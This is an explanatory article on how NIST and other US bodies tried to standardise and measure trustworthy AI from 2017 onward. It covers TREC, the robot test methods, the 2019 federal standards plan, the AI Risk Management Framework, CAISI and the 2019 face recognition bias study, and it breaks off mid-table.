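# NIST, government benchmarks and the measurement of trustworthy AI, 2017 to 2020

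## What standards, metrics, benchmarks and test beds are, and who makes them

Trustworthy AI is the name that governments and standards bodies adopted in the late 2010s for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. The term covers accuracy and, depending on the document, robustness, security, privacy, explainability and freedom from harmful bias. Between 2017 and 2020, several public bodies tried to make these qualities testable in a laboratory. In the United States these were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, and two agencies that fund research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). The European Commission and international standards committees worked on the same problem.

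They could build on the public tests of search engines, speech recognisers and robots that American agencies had run for decades. Those tests used a working vocabulary, and a spam filter, which sorts incoming email into an inbox and a junk folder, can illustrate most of it.

### The vocabulary

The usual definition of a standard in this field comes from *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a vocabulary better known as Guide 2, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two organizations reconfirmed it in February 2026. Under Guide 2, a document counts as a standard if its drafters reached consensus on it and a recognised body approved it. It sets out rules, guidance or characteristics that people can apply again and again to an activity or to what the activity produces, and its aim is "the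 optimum degree of order in a given context". A standard for spam filters might define spam and specify how vendors must report errors, but it need not set a minimum level of performance.

A metric is a defined procedure that turns observations of a system into a number, such as the share of spam messages that an email filter catches. A benchmark specifies a task, a dataset and a metric so that anyone can compare different systems. In a benchmark for spam filters, every filter would classify the same 1,000 emails and be scored against the same human labels with the same formula. A test bed is a shared environment of software, hardware or data in which people run systems under controlled conditions. A test bed for spam filters might be a mail server cut off from the internet, where testers replay a day's traffic and then change one thing at a time, or have a colleague try to get spam past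 the filter. Test beds are more useful than benchmarks for finding out why a score changes.

Sequestered data is test data that the evaluator keeps secret. Developers who have the 1,000 test emails can tune their filter until it sorts those emails perfectly, but their score will then be a poor guide to how well it sorts new email. Even an honest developer who tries fifty versions of a filter and keeps the one with the best score has fitted it slightly to the test.

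The metric itself hides a choice. Most filters give each message a score, say between 0 and 1, and somebody sets a threshold above which a message goes to junk. A false positive is a genuine message in the junk folder, and a false negative is a spam message in the inbox. Suppose a tester runs one filter over 1,000 messages, 200 of them spam, at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Spam sent to junk | Spam let through (false negatives) | Genuine mail sent to junk (false positives) | Genuine mail delivered |
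|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 760 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 60 | 4 | 796 |

At the lower threshold, the filter misses 10% of the spam and junks 5% of the genuine mail. At the higher one, it misses 30% and junks 0.5%. Overall accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is almost the same, at 94.0% for the lower threshold and 93.6% for the higher. A filter that blocked nothing would score 80%. Which threshold is better depends on whether losing a genuine message, such as a job offer, is worse than having to delete more spam by hand, which error counts don't measure.

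Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property that people use it to measure. Although the share of spam a filter catches is a valid measure of how well it catches spam, it is a poor measure of whether the filter is safe to rely on, because it doesn't count legitimate emails, such as a job offer, that the filter blocks.

### Who measures, who writes the rules and who pays

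NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. Ellen Voorhees, a computer scientist there, described it in a talk as "non-regulatory, non-defense". It could report that a spam filter loses 5% of genuine mail, but it could not fine the vendor or take the filter off the market. NIST has influence because other people use its measurements. By law and policy, it also coordinates the federal government's standards work with the private sector's.

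American standards are mostly voluntary, and private-sector committees write most of them. Federal agencies send experts and requirements to those committees. *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the NIST plan that Executive Order 13859 called for, explains that agencies can then cite the finished standard in a regulation or a purchase contract. A vendor may therefore ignore a voluntary standard until a customer or a regulator requires it.

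DARPA, which serves the Pentagon, and IARPA, which serves the intelligence agencies, pay universities and companies to attempt things that may not work. They also pay for tests of what they fund. IARPA dates from 2006 and was modeled on DARPA. It has no operational mission and hands its results to the intelligence agencies to use, according to IARPA's *About Us*. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said that a quarter of the agency's budget went to test and evaluation, in an interview talk covered by Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). Matheny's staff reviewed contracts every six months and relied on independent third parties for evaluation. About 70% of projects ended in a successful transfer to an agency. Matheny thought that was too many, and that a rate of 50% would mean IARPA was picking hard enough problems.

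NIST has often been that third party. It ran yearly tests of machine translation for GALE, a DARPA language programme, and counted the edits needed to make the output fluent and accurate, according to NIST's *Past Projects*.

The arrangement grew out of sponsors' distrust of AI research. After an early boom in the field had collapsed, the DARPA manager Charles Wayne restarted funding for language research in the mid-1980s by making evaluation central, and no other kind of programme could have been funded in America at the time, according to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019). The Linguistic Data Consortium's slides *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) explain that an objective metric, applied by a neutral agent to shared data, would protect sponsors against "glamour and deceit". Each project began with a detailed definition of the task. NIST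 wrote the scoring software and published it at the start, along with training and development data, but withheld the evaluation data for periodic public tests. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) report that the approach worked, although many researchers hated it and one complaint was that it was "like being in first grade again".

### The Text Retrieval Conference

The longest-running example is NIST's Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC. Around 1990, researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, had only tiny public test collections, and laboratories scored their systems in ways that nobody could compare. Donna Harman of NIST, who was building a large collection for a DARPA programme, persuaded DARPA to let everyone use it. The largest popular collection until then had held about 12,000 documents. The first TREC, in 1992, offered about 750,000,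 according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). Harman's *Overview of TREC-1* reported that 25 groups took part, and by 2019 NIST counted more than 250 over the life of the series.

A test collection consists of documents, a set of information needs (TREC calls them topics), and judgments of which documents are relevant to which topic. The judgments take the most work, and nobody can read 750,000 documents for each of 50 topics, so TREC uses a method called pooling. NIST's assessors write the topics, and each participating group runs its own system and sends back a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents per topic. NIST merges the submissions into a pool without duplicates, the assessors judge what is in the pool, and everything outside it counts as irrelevant. This is why Voorhees says in *Using Challenge Problems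 to Drive Technology* that no single organisation could build test sets as good. A pool from one company's search engine would contain only what that engine can find, so a rival engine that found better documents would be marked down for returning them.

TREC uses a mild form of sequestration. According to NIST's *TREC Lingo*, teams get training data months ahead but get the evaluation data, without the relevance labels, only shortly before the deadline. In the strict form, the evaluator keeps the data and runs the developers' software on its own machines.

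NIST's *Overview* of TREC reports that retrieval effectiveness roughly doubled in six years. The test questions changed every year, so easier questions could have explained the rise, but one group of researchers ran successive years' systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had still improved significantly by 1997. The evidence of economic benefit is weaker. Rowe and colleagues, working under contract to NIST, estimated a return of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent, largely by asking researchers what TREC had been worth to them. Google's chief economist Hal Varian, whom they interviewed, praised the programme but thought its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s, when its collections no longer matched the size of those that search companies used.

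A more basic objection is that relevance is a matter of opinion. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested how much this matters by having additional assessors judge the same documents. They disagreed a lot, with an overlap (documents that all of them called relevant, divided by documents that any of them did) of about 0.36. But rankings of the competing systems based on different sets of judgments had a correlation of about 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. So the choice of assessors affects TREC's absolute scores but mostly not its ranking of systems.

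That result held up when Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had eight retrieval researchers re-judge a heavily used TREC collection from 2019. Overlap between the judgments fell to 0.15, but the correlation between system rankings stayed at 0.90. They also scored the human judges as if they were search systems. The humans reached about 0.81 on a scale that runs to 1, and the best current systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. Some systems dropped sharply under the new judgments, a sign that years of tuning had fitted them to the original assessors' preferences. Beyond 0.81, a higher score on that collection may no longer mean better search. This is a failure of construct validity that develops as the collection ages, because the same metric no longer measures the same thing.

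NIST still runs TREC. Its *Call for Participation* (2026) listed seven tracks, one of which ranks AI judges by how well their relevance labels agree with those of human assessors. The rules bar participants from using their results in advertising.

### Test methods for emergency robots

NIST's other model case is robot testing, which relies more on physical materials such as plywood and gravel than on data. Bomb technicians and rescue teams wanted robots that could go in first, but found manufacturers' specifications hard to compare. NIST broke their missions into elementary tasks, such as climbing stairs, crossing sand, reading a chart through the robot's camera or keeping radio contact around a corner, and built a cheap, reproducible test for each.

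NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* sets out four elements of every test method: an apparatus, a procedure for the operator, a metric (such as the number of repetitions completed and the time taken) and a fault condition that defines failure. The usual target is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of completing ten repetitions without a failure, so ten clean runs give about 89% confidence and meet the target. One failure in ten lowers the confidence to about 62%, and the testers then have to continue to 20 or 30 repetitions.

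None of this is secret. NIST wants teams to practise on the apparatus because a robot that has learned to climb the test stairs can probably climb other stairs. Secrecy matters when a system can pass a test without acquiring the ability being tested, as a filter can by memorising 1,000 emails without learning anything that applies to the next one.

NIST also deliberately standardised only the tests, not the robots. The methods have no pass mark, and each fire department or army unit decides what performance it needs. According to NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots*, last updated in 2025, the project had developed more than 50 test methods, of which more than 20 had been published as standards by ASTM International, a private standards body. Buyers had used the ground robot tests to specify purchases worth over $60 million.

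### Why "trustworthy", and why it is harder to measure

TREC and the robot tests succeeded under favourable conditions. Everyone involved agreed on the task and worked on the same documents or ramps. The tests also had a right answer or, in TREC's case, human judgments stable enough to stand in for one.

"Trustworthy", the policy word of 2017 to 2019, meant more than that. In its 2019 plan, NIST argued largely on economic grounds that more trust in AI would speed its adoption and so lead to growth and innovation. Others used the word out of ethical concern. The new ISO/IEC committee on AI had trustworthiness on its agenda, and the OECD's member countries, including the United States, had just adopted a set of AI principles. The word probably appealed partly because people who wanted faster adoption and people who feared harm could both support it.

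It also blurs the distinction between trust, which is an attitude people have, and trustworthiness, which is a property of the thing they rely on. Users may trust a bad spam filter for years because they never look in the junk folder. A survey can measure how much they trust the filter, but a standard for the filter has to address whether it is trustworthy.

That property is several properties, and most of them have no set of correct answers to test against. To measure the filter's accuracy, a tester compares its output with the labels. Spammers will change their messages once they learn how the filter works, so a good result on security covers only the attacks that somebody tried. To test for bias, someone must first decide which groups of senders to compare and on which kind of error. NIST noted that privacy risk varies with the use, the type of data and the culture. The properties can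 also conflict. A filter that keeps more of everyone's mail to learn from may catch more spam but expose more private correspondence, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

The list of characteristics that make AI trustworthy was itself unsettled. NIST's plan names seven in its main text, adds an eighth, accountability, in a box, and deals with privacy separately. NIST conceded in the same document that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that submitted comments for the plan, pointed out that a law might require a court's software to be transparent, but nobody can objectively establish whether a system complies until a standard defines algorithmic transparency and how to measure it.

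## The 2019 federal plan for AI standards

On 11 February 2019 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the order concerned research funding, federal data and training, but one clause gave NIST 180 days to plan how federal agencies should help develop standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. Trump wanted standards that would make AI systems harder to attack and give the public confidence in them, and he wanted international standards to promote American priorities. The plan had to identify the standards the government most needed, the standards bodies that agencies should join, and the opportunities for and obstacles to American leadership.

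NIST issued a request for information on 1 May, which drew 97 comments, and held a workshop on 30 May for more than 400 people, about half of them online. Its draft plan was dated 2 July and still had a blank executive summary. NIST took comments on the draft until 19 July, which gave outsiders about two and a half weeks to challenge its account of what "trustworthy" means. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 submissions, from companies, trade associations, research centres, individuals and other federal agencies. NIST was still changing its account of "trustworthy" in the last month before the finished plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, which is dated 9 August, one day before the deadline.

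### Nine areas of standards

The plan's first table sorts AI standards into nine areas and shows whether those in each area were available, in development or both. The second column here gives an example of what each area covers.

| Area | Example of what it covers | Available in August 2019 | In development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and terminology | The meaning of "AI system" | Yes | Yes |
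| Data and knowledge | Data quality and exchange | Yes | Yes |
| Human interaction | Usability and accessibility | Yes | Yes |
| Metrics | How to calculate a score | Yes | Yes |
| Networking | Wireless links between vehicles | Yes | Yes |
| Performance testing and reporting | Tests of prototypes and working systems | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | Safe machinery | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management | Information security risks | Yes | Yes |
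| Trustworthiness | Explainability, resiliency, objectivity | No | Yes |

Trustworthiness is the only one of the nine areas with no standards listed as available, but the label "available" overstated what existed for the other eight. An area received the label if a standards body had approved any relevant standard, and committees had written many of these for other technologies. The new ISO/IEC committee on AI, for instance, had published three documents, all about big data. Clouse (2019), an individual commenter, warned that the label could give the false impression that no further work was needed, and suggested "Related Standards Available?" instead. NIST kept the label and added a footnote saying that the standards were subject to revision.

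The metrics row seems inconsistent with NIST's statement in the same document that the ability to measure trustworthiness was limited. The mismatch arises because most of the metrics named in an appendix measure accuracy. They include precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant), recall (the share of relevant documents that a system retrieves) and BLEU, which scores a machine translation by its overlap with human ones. Only one metric on the list, CLEVER, estimates how robust a neural network is. Elsewhere the appendix mentions an IBM toolkit with seventy metrics related to fairness, but there was no agreement on which fairness metrics a standard should use.

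### A changing list of characteristics

NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI changed between May and August, and NIST did not define each characteristic individually. The request for information gave a few examples, the draft had a fuller list, and the final plan had two lists that differed by one item.

| Characteristic | Request, May | Draft, July | Plan's main text, August | Box in the plan, August |
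|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | – | – | – |
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Resiliency | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Objectivity | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | – | – | – | Yes |

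By August, privacy appeared only in a second table, next to governance and to societal and ethical considerations. NIST had changed its label for the standards in that table from "additional" in the draft to "non-technical" in the final plan. It reasoned that privacy standards often concern an organisation's overall conduct and may have nothing specific to do with AI. NIST was also preparing a separate Privacy Framework. IBM (2019) had asked it to build any privacy work on that framework, and a footnote in the final plan does so. Still, "non-technical" is a strange label for privacy. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, is more exact than anything then available for explainability, and NIST had just run a competition based on it.

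NIST did not include fairness in its list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Three research and advocacy groups that study the risks of AI, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), asked NIST to add "fairness and accountability" because algorithmic bias was so widespread. NIST added accountability, but only in the box. Day, Ashlock and Bowmaster, who worked at the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, had noticed that the draft used the word "fairness" once. The final plan has "objectivity" instead, which may have been a substitute for fairness, but nobody could build a test for it without a definition. NIST also deleted the draft's acknowledgment that there was still much discussion about which characteristics belonged on the list.

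The problem persisted after the plan. In 2021 NIST circulated a draft paper on users' trust in AI that named nine characteristics, the eight from the box plus privacy. The Future of Life Institute (2022) asked for definitions and noted that the table of contents listed a table that might have contained them, but the draft did not include it.

### Did ethics have a scientific basis?

NIST reported broad agreement that AI standards should account for societal and ethical considerations, but conceded that it was unclear how to do this or "whether there is yet sufficient scientific and technical basis" for such provisions.

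Some commenters had similar doubts about trustworthiness in general. CSET (2019), a think tank at Georgetown University, called the technical and conceptual foundations for AI standards "far from complete", especially for safety and trustworthiness. Microsoft (2019) noted that metrics could so far quantify only a limited number of the attributes of AI systems. The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners objected that NIST's second table listed work in progress on ethical standards, and asked NIST to say so next to the concession, which it did not do. The objection is fairly weak, because a committee can start an ethics project without knowing how to test the requirements it will set. The engineering association IEEE had begun a series of such projects in 2016, and all were still in development.

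A better objection is that the concession does not separate measuring a gap between groups from deciding how large a gap is acceptable. If a spam filter junks more genuine mail from one group of senders than from another, a tester can measure the gap with labelled messages, a record of who sent them and ordinary statistics. Those measurements cannot settle whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable. NIST was right to doubt that science could set the acceptable level, but its doubt was too broad if it also covered measurement. In the same year, NIST itself compared the errors of 189 face recognition algorithms across groups of people.

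NIST left it to others to decide what was acceptable. At Microsoft's suggestion, it added a sentence stating that specialists in law and ethics should consider such matters. Microsoft had argued that engineers on standards committees could hardly be expected to do so. But an engineer who picks a metric still makes part of the ethical choice, because a filter can treat two groups alike on one kind of error and very differently on another.

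Commenters also disagreed about how the draft treated risk. It made the role of ethics in a standard depend on the degree of risk to humans, and SIIA (2019), a software trade association, supported this. The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners feared that readers would conclude that low-risk systems needed no ethics at all. NIST kept the principle but broadened it to cover the type, likelihood, degree and consequence of risk. The same groups asked NIST to delete a sentence that let system owners decide which risks to accept, because owners don't bear all the harm. For example, a job applicant may miss an offer because of the spam threshold a mail provider set. NIST kept the sentence, but added users alongside owners and limited both to what existing regulations and policies allow. It did adopt, word for word, the groups' proposal that standards should help AI systems work in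 a "robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles".

### When to write a standard

NIST's caution about trustworthiness rested partly on the argument that standards can come too early or too late. If a committee writes a standard before engineers understand the technology, the standard may lock in a bad choice. In the 1990s, for example, a standard for spam filters might have required lists of forbidden words and held back the statistical filters that later worked better. If the committee waits too long, some products already dominate the market and their makers have little reason to change. For example, three large mail providers that each report errors in their own way might ignore a late standard for error reports.

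NIST used this argument to sort its nine areas. It judged terminology, data, human interaction, metrics, networking and performance testing to be ready for standards. Safety, risk management and some aspects of trustworthiness, such as explainability and security, needed more research first.

CSET suggested that performance-based standards would reduce the danger of setting standards early, because they specify a result and leave the design open. NIST already preferred such standards, and for robots it had gone further by standardising only the tests. But a performance-based standard needs a way to measure performance, and explainability and objectivity had none. Microsoft added that metrics in a standard stay fixed while the technology advances. Search systems later outgrew TREC's 2019 collection in a similar way.

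NIST also left out a drawback of waiting for the science to mature. CSET argued that commercial pressure to reach the market quickly could lead companies to neglect safety standards. It gave the example of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how fast hardware and software train and run AI models. If the government waits, companies will keep measuring what they find useful, which may not include safety.

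### What agencies were to do

NIST wanted eight kinds of tool to accompany the standards: datasets in standard formats, ways of representing knowledge, documented use cases, testing methods, metrics, benchmarks, test beds and auditing tools. Much of this continued the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a 2016 White House document updated in June 2019. Its sixth strategy, to measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks, called for a broad range of AI standards, new benchmarks, more test beds and the involvement of companies and researchers in all of them. NIST cited TREC and its robot tests as models, but noted that each covered a single domain.

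Among the commenters, SIIA wanted to prioritise auditing tools for systems that help decide who gets credit or a job. Microsoft objected to standardising datasets, which may be commercially valuable, and proposed standardising only their descriptions. CSET asked for a National AI Testbed, where researchers could work securely with sensitive federal data and with models open to misuse. The final plan endorses test beds but doesn't propose a national one.

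NIST distinguished four levels of agency engagement in work on standards. Monitoring means only following a committee's work. Participating means sending comments and may include sitting in as an observer. Influencing means supplying expertise and working directly with companies and foreign delegations, and leading means convening the group or editing the standard.

NIST left each agency to choose its level of involvement and its committees. Trump had asked for the names of standards bodies that agencies should join, but NIST deliberately gave none of them priority and listed the active ones in an appendix. Several commenters on the draft had wanted more guidance. The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners asked NIST to match standards bodies to the areas in its tables, and CSET asked for specific venues. Ashlock, in the comments from Day and colleagues, complained that the draft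 offered principles when it should have named areas to prioritise. Inside Global Tech (2019), a law firm's blog, noted that even the final version made no specific recommendations to agencies.

The plan's recommendations to the government as a whole were:

1. Improve coordination and expertise, through a federal standards coordinator and better careers for staff who work on standards.
2. Fund research on how to build trustworthiness into standards, including metrics and datasets for reliability and robustness.
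3. Work with companies and universities on benchmarks, test beds and access to federal data.
4. Promote American priorities abroad, exchange information with like-minded countries and track other governments' strategies.

NIST suggested lead agencies for many of these tasks but set no budgets or deadlines. A GSA employee had proposed replacing NIST's call to "grow a cadre" of skilled staff with a call to invest $100 million in recruiting and retraining, but NIST kept its own wording.

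### What followed in Washington

NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022, gives the account of progress that Congress had requested. By then Elham Tabassi, the contact for the 2019 consultation, had become the coordinator. A working group on AI standards had brought agencies together since April 2021. It was much like the coordination board that the Information Technology Industry Council had requested in its *Response to Draft “Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards”* (2019). When NIST surveyed the agencies, nearly all of them said AI was relevant to their work, but their direct participation in standards was "minimal". Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources, which supports the GSA employee's point about money.

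NIST listed new research projects, reports and workshops on explainability, bias, security, user trust and evaluation. This was a lot of activity, but the report to Congress gives little sign that trustworthiness had become easier to measure. NIST still described bias as "insufficiently defined".

Congress had meanwhile put much of the programme into law through the National AI Initiative Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2021. The act required NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI and for testing bias in training data and applications, and to develop a voluntary risk management framework with common definitions of the aspects of trustworthiness. Congress's own list of those aspects restored privacy and robustness, added fairness, bias and ethics, and included neither accuracy nor accountability. NIST therefore had to define the items it had placed among "non-technical"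 standards in 2019.

### From trustworthiness to risk

While NIST was preparing the framework, ITI asked it to consider whether it meant to build a trustworthiness framework or a risk management framework. A trustworthiness framework would describe the properties of a good system, while a risk management framework would describe what an organisation should do about possible harm.

Most of the advice in the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, concerns organisations rather than AI systems themselves. It groups their work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out the context and who could be harmed), measure, and manage (decide what to do about each risk). The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable;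 privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

Under "measure", organisations choose metrics for the most significant risks, test before deployment and regularly afterwards, and check whether the metrics still work. They may use qualitative methods as well as numbers, and they document the risks that they can't or won't measure. In the framework, NIST acknowledged that there was still no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, a problem it had admitted in 2019, and it responded by asking organisations to be open about the gaps.

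Following the framework is weak evidence of how good a system is. NIST set no level of acceptable risk, and compliance is voluntary. Two mail providers could follow every step, and one could choose a filter that junks 0.5% of genuine mail while the other chooses one that junks 5%. An auditor could use each provider's record of its reasons, but a customer would need a shared test to compare the filters.

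### The AI Safety Institute and CAISI

Shared tests became more urgent as general-purpose language models spread. After President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate advanced models. In June 2025, under President Trump, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes its mission as being industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards.

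CAISI's focus is narrower than the 2019 agenda. It mainly evaluates what a model can do and how secure it is, and pays much less attention to whether the model is fair or explainable. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated two Chinese open-weight models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In May of that year it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026).

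CAISI has also begun to write guidance on how to run a good test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, which contains voluntary practices for benchmarking language models and was open for comment until 31 March. NIST said there that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge", more than six years after the plan had marked standards for metrics and performance testing as available.

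In a companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) proposed that evaluators state an explicit statistical model of their results. According to a summary by the blog Future Ethics, one fault they found is that evaluators confuse accuracy on a benchmark's own questions with accuracy in general. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions is 80%. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set, such as all questions in school physics, 80% is only an estimate of its accuracy on that set, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%, so another model that scores 84% may be no better on the larger set.

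The method that Keller and colleagues explored is the generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, if *p* is the probability that a model answers a given question correctly, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*

where *a* stands for the model's ability and *b* for how easy the question is. The evaluator treats the questions as draws from a larger population and estimates *a*, along with how much the questions vary in difficulty. This gives a more honest margin of error and shows which questions are hard. It doesn't help with construct validity, since a precise score on physics questions doesn't show whether a model is safe to rely on in a laboratory. The result also depends on the questions being like a random sample, and people who build benchmarks rarely choose them that way.

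AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to test than models that answer questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded to the draft guide with findings on how reliably agents perform. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published its own best practices (NAAIMES 2026). It referred readers to NIST's guide and other work for difficulties specific to agents, such as designing the sandbox they run in.

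NIST also changed how it contributes to standards. It now writes "zero drafts", early texts that private standards bodies can develop into standards. This should shorten the wait that NIST warned about in its 2019 argument on timing. One zero draft covers the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI. In its outline for that draft, NIST (2025) planned an overarching framework that would help practitioners design tests suited to their own systems, without setting one test for everyone. It meant the framework to fit with ISO/IEC standards.

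NIST does supply the test for some subjects. On 27 July 2026 it announced AITE, an evaluation programme that uses sequestered data. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This approach is close to the one that worked for TREC, and it has the same limit, because performance in three domains is a small part of what the 2019 plan meant by trustworthy.

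The Risk Management Framework remains voluntary, and its contents have become political. In March, NIST (2026) listed among its tasks revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is unclear what this revision would do to the phrase "fair, with harmful bias managed". The list also included publishing guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves. NIST also reported that CAISI has agreed to support evaluations when the GSA buys AI for USAi, a service for federal agencies, so a voluntary test could influence what the government buys.

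## Bias in face recognition: NIST's 2019 test of 189 algorithms

Bias is easier to measure in face recognition than in most other uses of AI, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A tester who knows which pairs match, and the age, sex and race of the people shown, can count an algorithm's mistakes for each group. A difference in error rates or scores between groups is called a demographic differential.

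NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) was a standing evaluation to which companies and universities could submit algorithms, and since 2017 it had regularly included figures on demographic effects. NIST published the full study of these effects in December 2019. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019; NISTIR 8280) compared the errors of 189 algorithms across groups that differed in sex, age, and race or country of birth.

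### Two tasks and two kinds of error

A face recognition algorithm finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a list of numbers, usually with a neural network that its developer trained on labelled photographs of other people. To compare two photographs, the algorithm compares their lists and produces a similarity score on a scale that each vendor defines. Whoever operates the system sets a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match.

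One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity, as when a phone compares its user with its registered owner or a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. One-to-many identification searches a database, called a gallery, for anyone who resembles the person in a new photograph. A licensing office might search its gallery to catch people applying for a second driving licence under another name.

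The false match rate (FMR) is the false positive rate of verification, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the false negative rate. At a threshold *T*:

FMR(*T*) = impostor comparisons that score *T* or more ÷ all impostor comparisons

FNMR(*T*) = genuine comparisons that score below *T* ÷ all genuine comparisons

An impostor comparison is any comparison of images of two different people, even if no one is trying to deceive. As with the spam filter, a higher threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

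For searches, the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return somebody above the threshold. The false negative rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them.

Who is harmed by an error depends on how the algorithm is used. If a phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner can try again, but a false match lets somebody else in. When an immigration service searches for visa fraud, a false positive may lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, while a false negative helps the person committing the fraud. A higher error rate for a group can therefore benefit its members as well as harm them.

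Searching also magnifies small differences in false match rates. If a search algorithm compares a new photograph with each of *N* people, and each comparison has an independent chance *f* of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. For a gallery of 1,000 people and a false match rate of 0.00003, that is about 3%. For a group with a rate 100 times higher, it is about 95%. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the effect is larger when people from the affected group are both in the gallery and among those searched for. The formula doesn't apply to some search algorithms, which work differently.

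Investigators often search without a threshold and look through, say, the 50 most similar faces. Every search for someone outside the gallery then returns 50 wrong people, whatever group the person belongs to, so differences between groups in the algorithm's false positive rate no longer matter. The result depends on how well the human reviewer rejects the wrong faces, which Grother and colleagues did not test.

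### The photographs and the pairs

The 189 algorithms came from 99 developers, mostly companies, and NIST described them as a majority of the industry. They were prototypes, not necessarily products on sale. NIST ran them as black boxes on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The images were sequestered, so the developers had no access to them.

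The four collections differed in quality and in their labels:

| Collection | Photo quality | Label, besides age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| US police mugshots | High | Race |
| Photos from applicants for immigration benefits | High | Country of birth |
| Visa photos | High | Country of birth |
| Photos of travellers at US border crossings | Lower | Country of birth |

Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other three collections, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a proxy for race, and limited the analysis to 24 countries, in seven regions, that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration. The proxy is reasonable for countries such as Poland or Vietnam, and country is of interest in itself to a border agency. But it is coarse, and it can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of face shape or of how people in a country are usually photographed. The researchers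 chose not to estimate skin tone from the images because the algorithm used to estimate it might also perform differently across demographic groups.

In the largest experiment, 126 verification algorithms each compared about 442,000 application photos with a similar number of photos of other people, which gave 195 billion impostor comparisons per algorithm. Results depend heavily on how the tester pairs people, because random pairing mostly produces easy cases, such as a young Polish woman and an elderly Nigerian man. A real impostor with a choice of stolen passports would pick one belonging to someone of the same sex and about the same age, from the same part of the world.

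Grother and colleagues used an algorithm from Imperial College London, one of the more accurate in the test, to show how much the choice of pairs matters. In every country, its false match rate rose more than tenfold when they paired people of the same sex, age group and country instead of pairing people at random. Biometric tests had traditionally used random or exhaustive pairing, so they underestimated false match rates in the situations where false matches are most likely.

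### One threshold for everybody

Most real systems apply one threshold to all users, so a fair comparison of groups must also use a single threshold. Suppose a border gate's threshold gives a false match rate of 0.0001 for group A and 0.01 for group B. A million impostor attempts in each group would produce 100 false matches in group A and 10,000 in group B.

A researcher could make this gap disappear by choosing a separate threshold for each group. Here are invented figures for both groups at two thresholds:

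| Threshold | Group A, FMR | Group A, FNMR | Group B, FMR | Group B, FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
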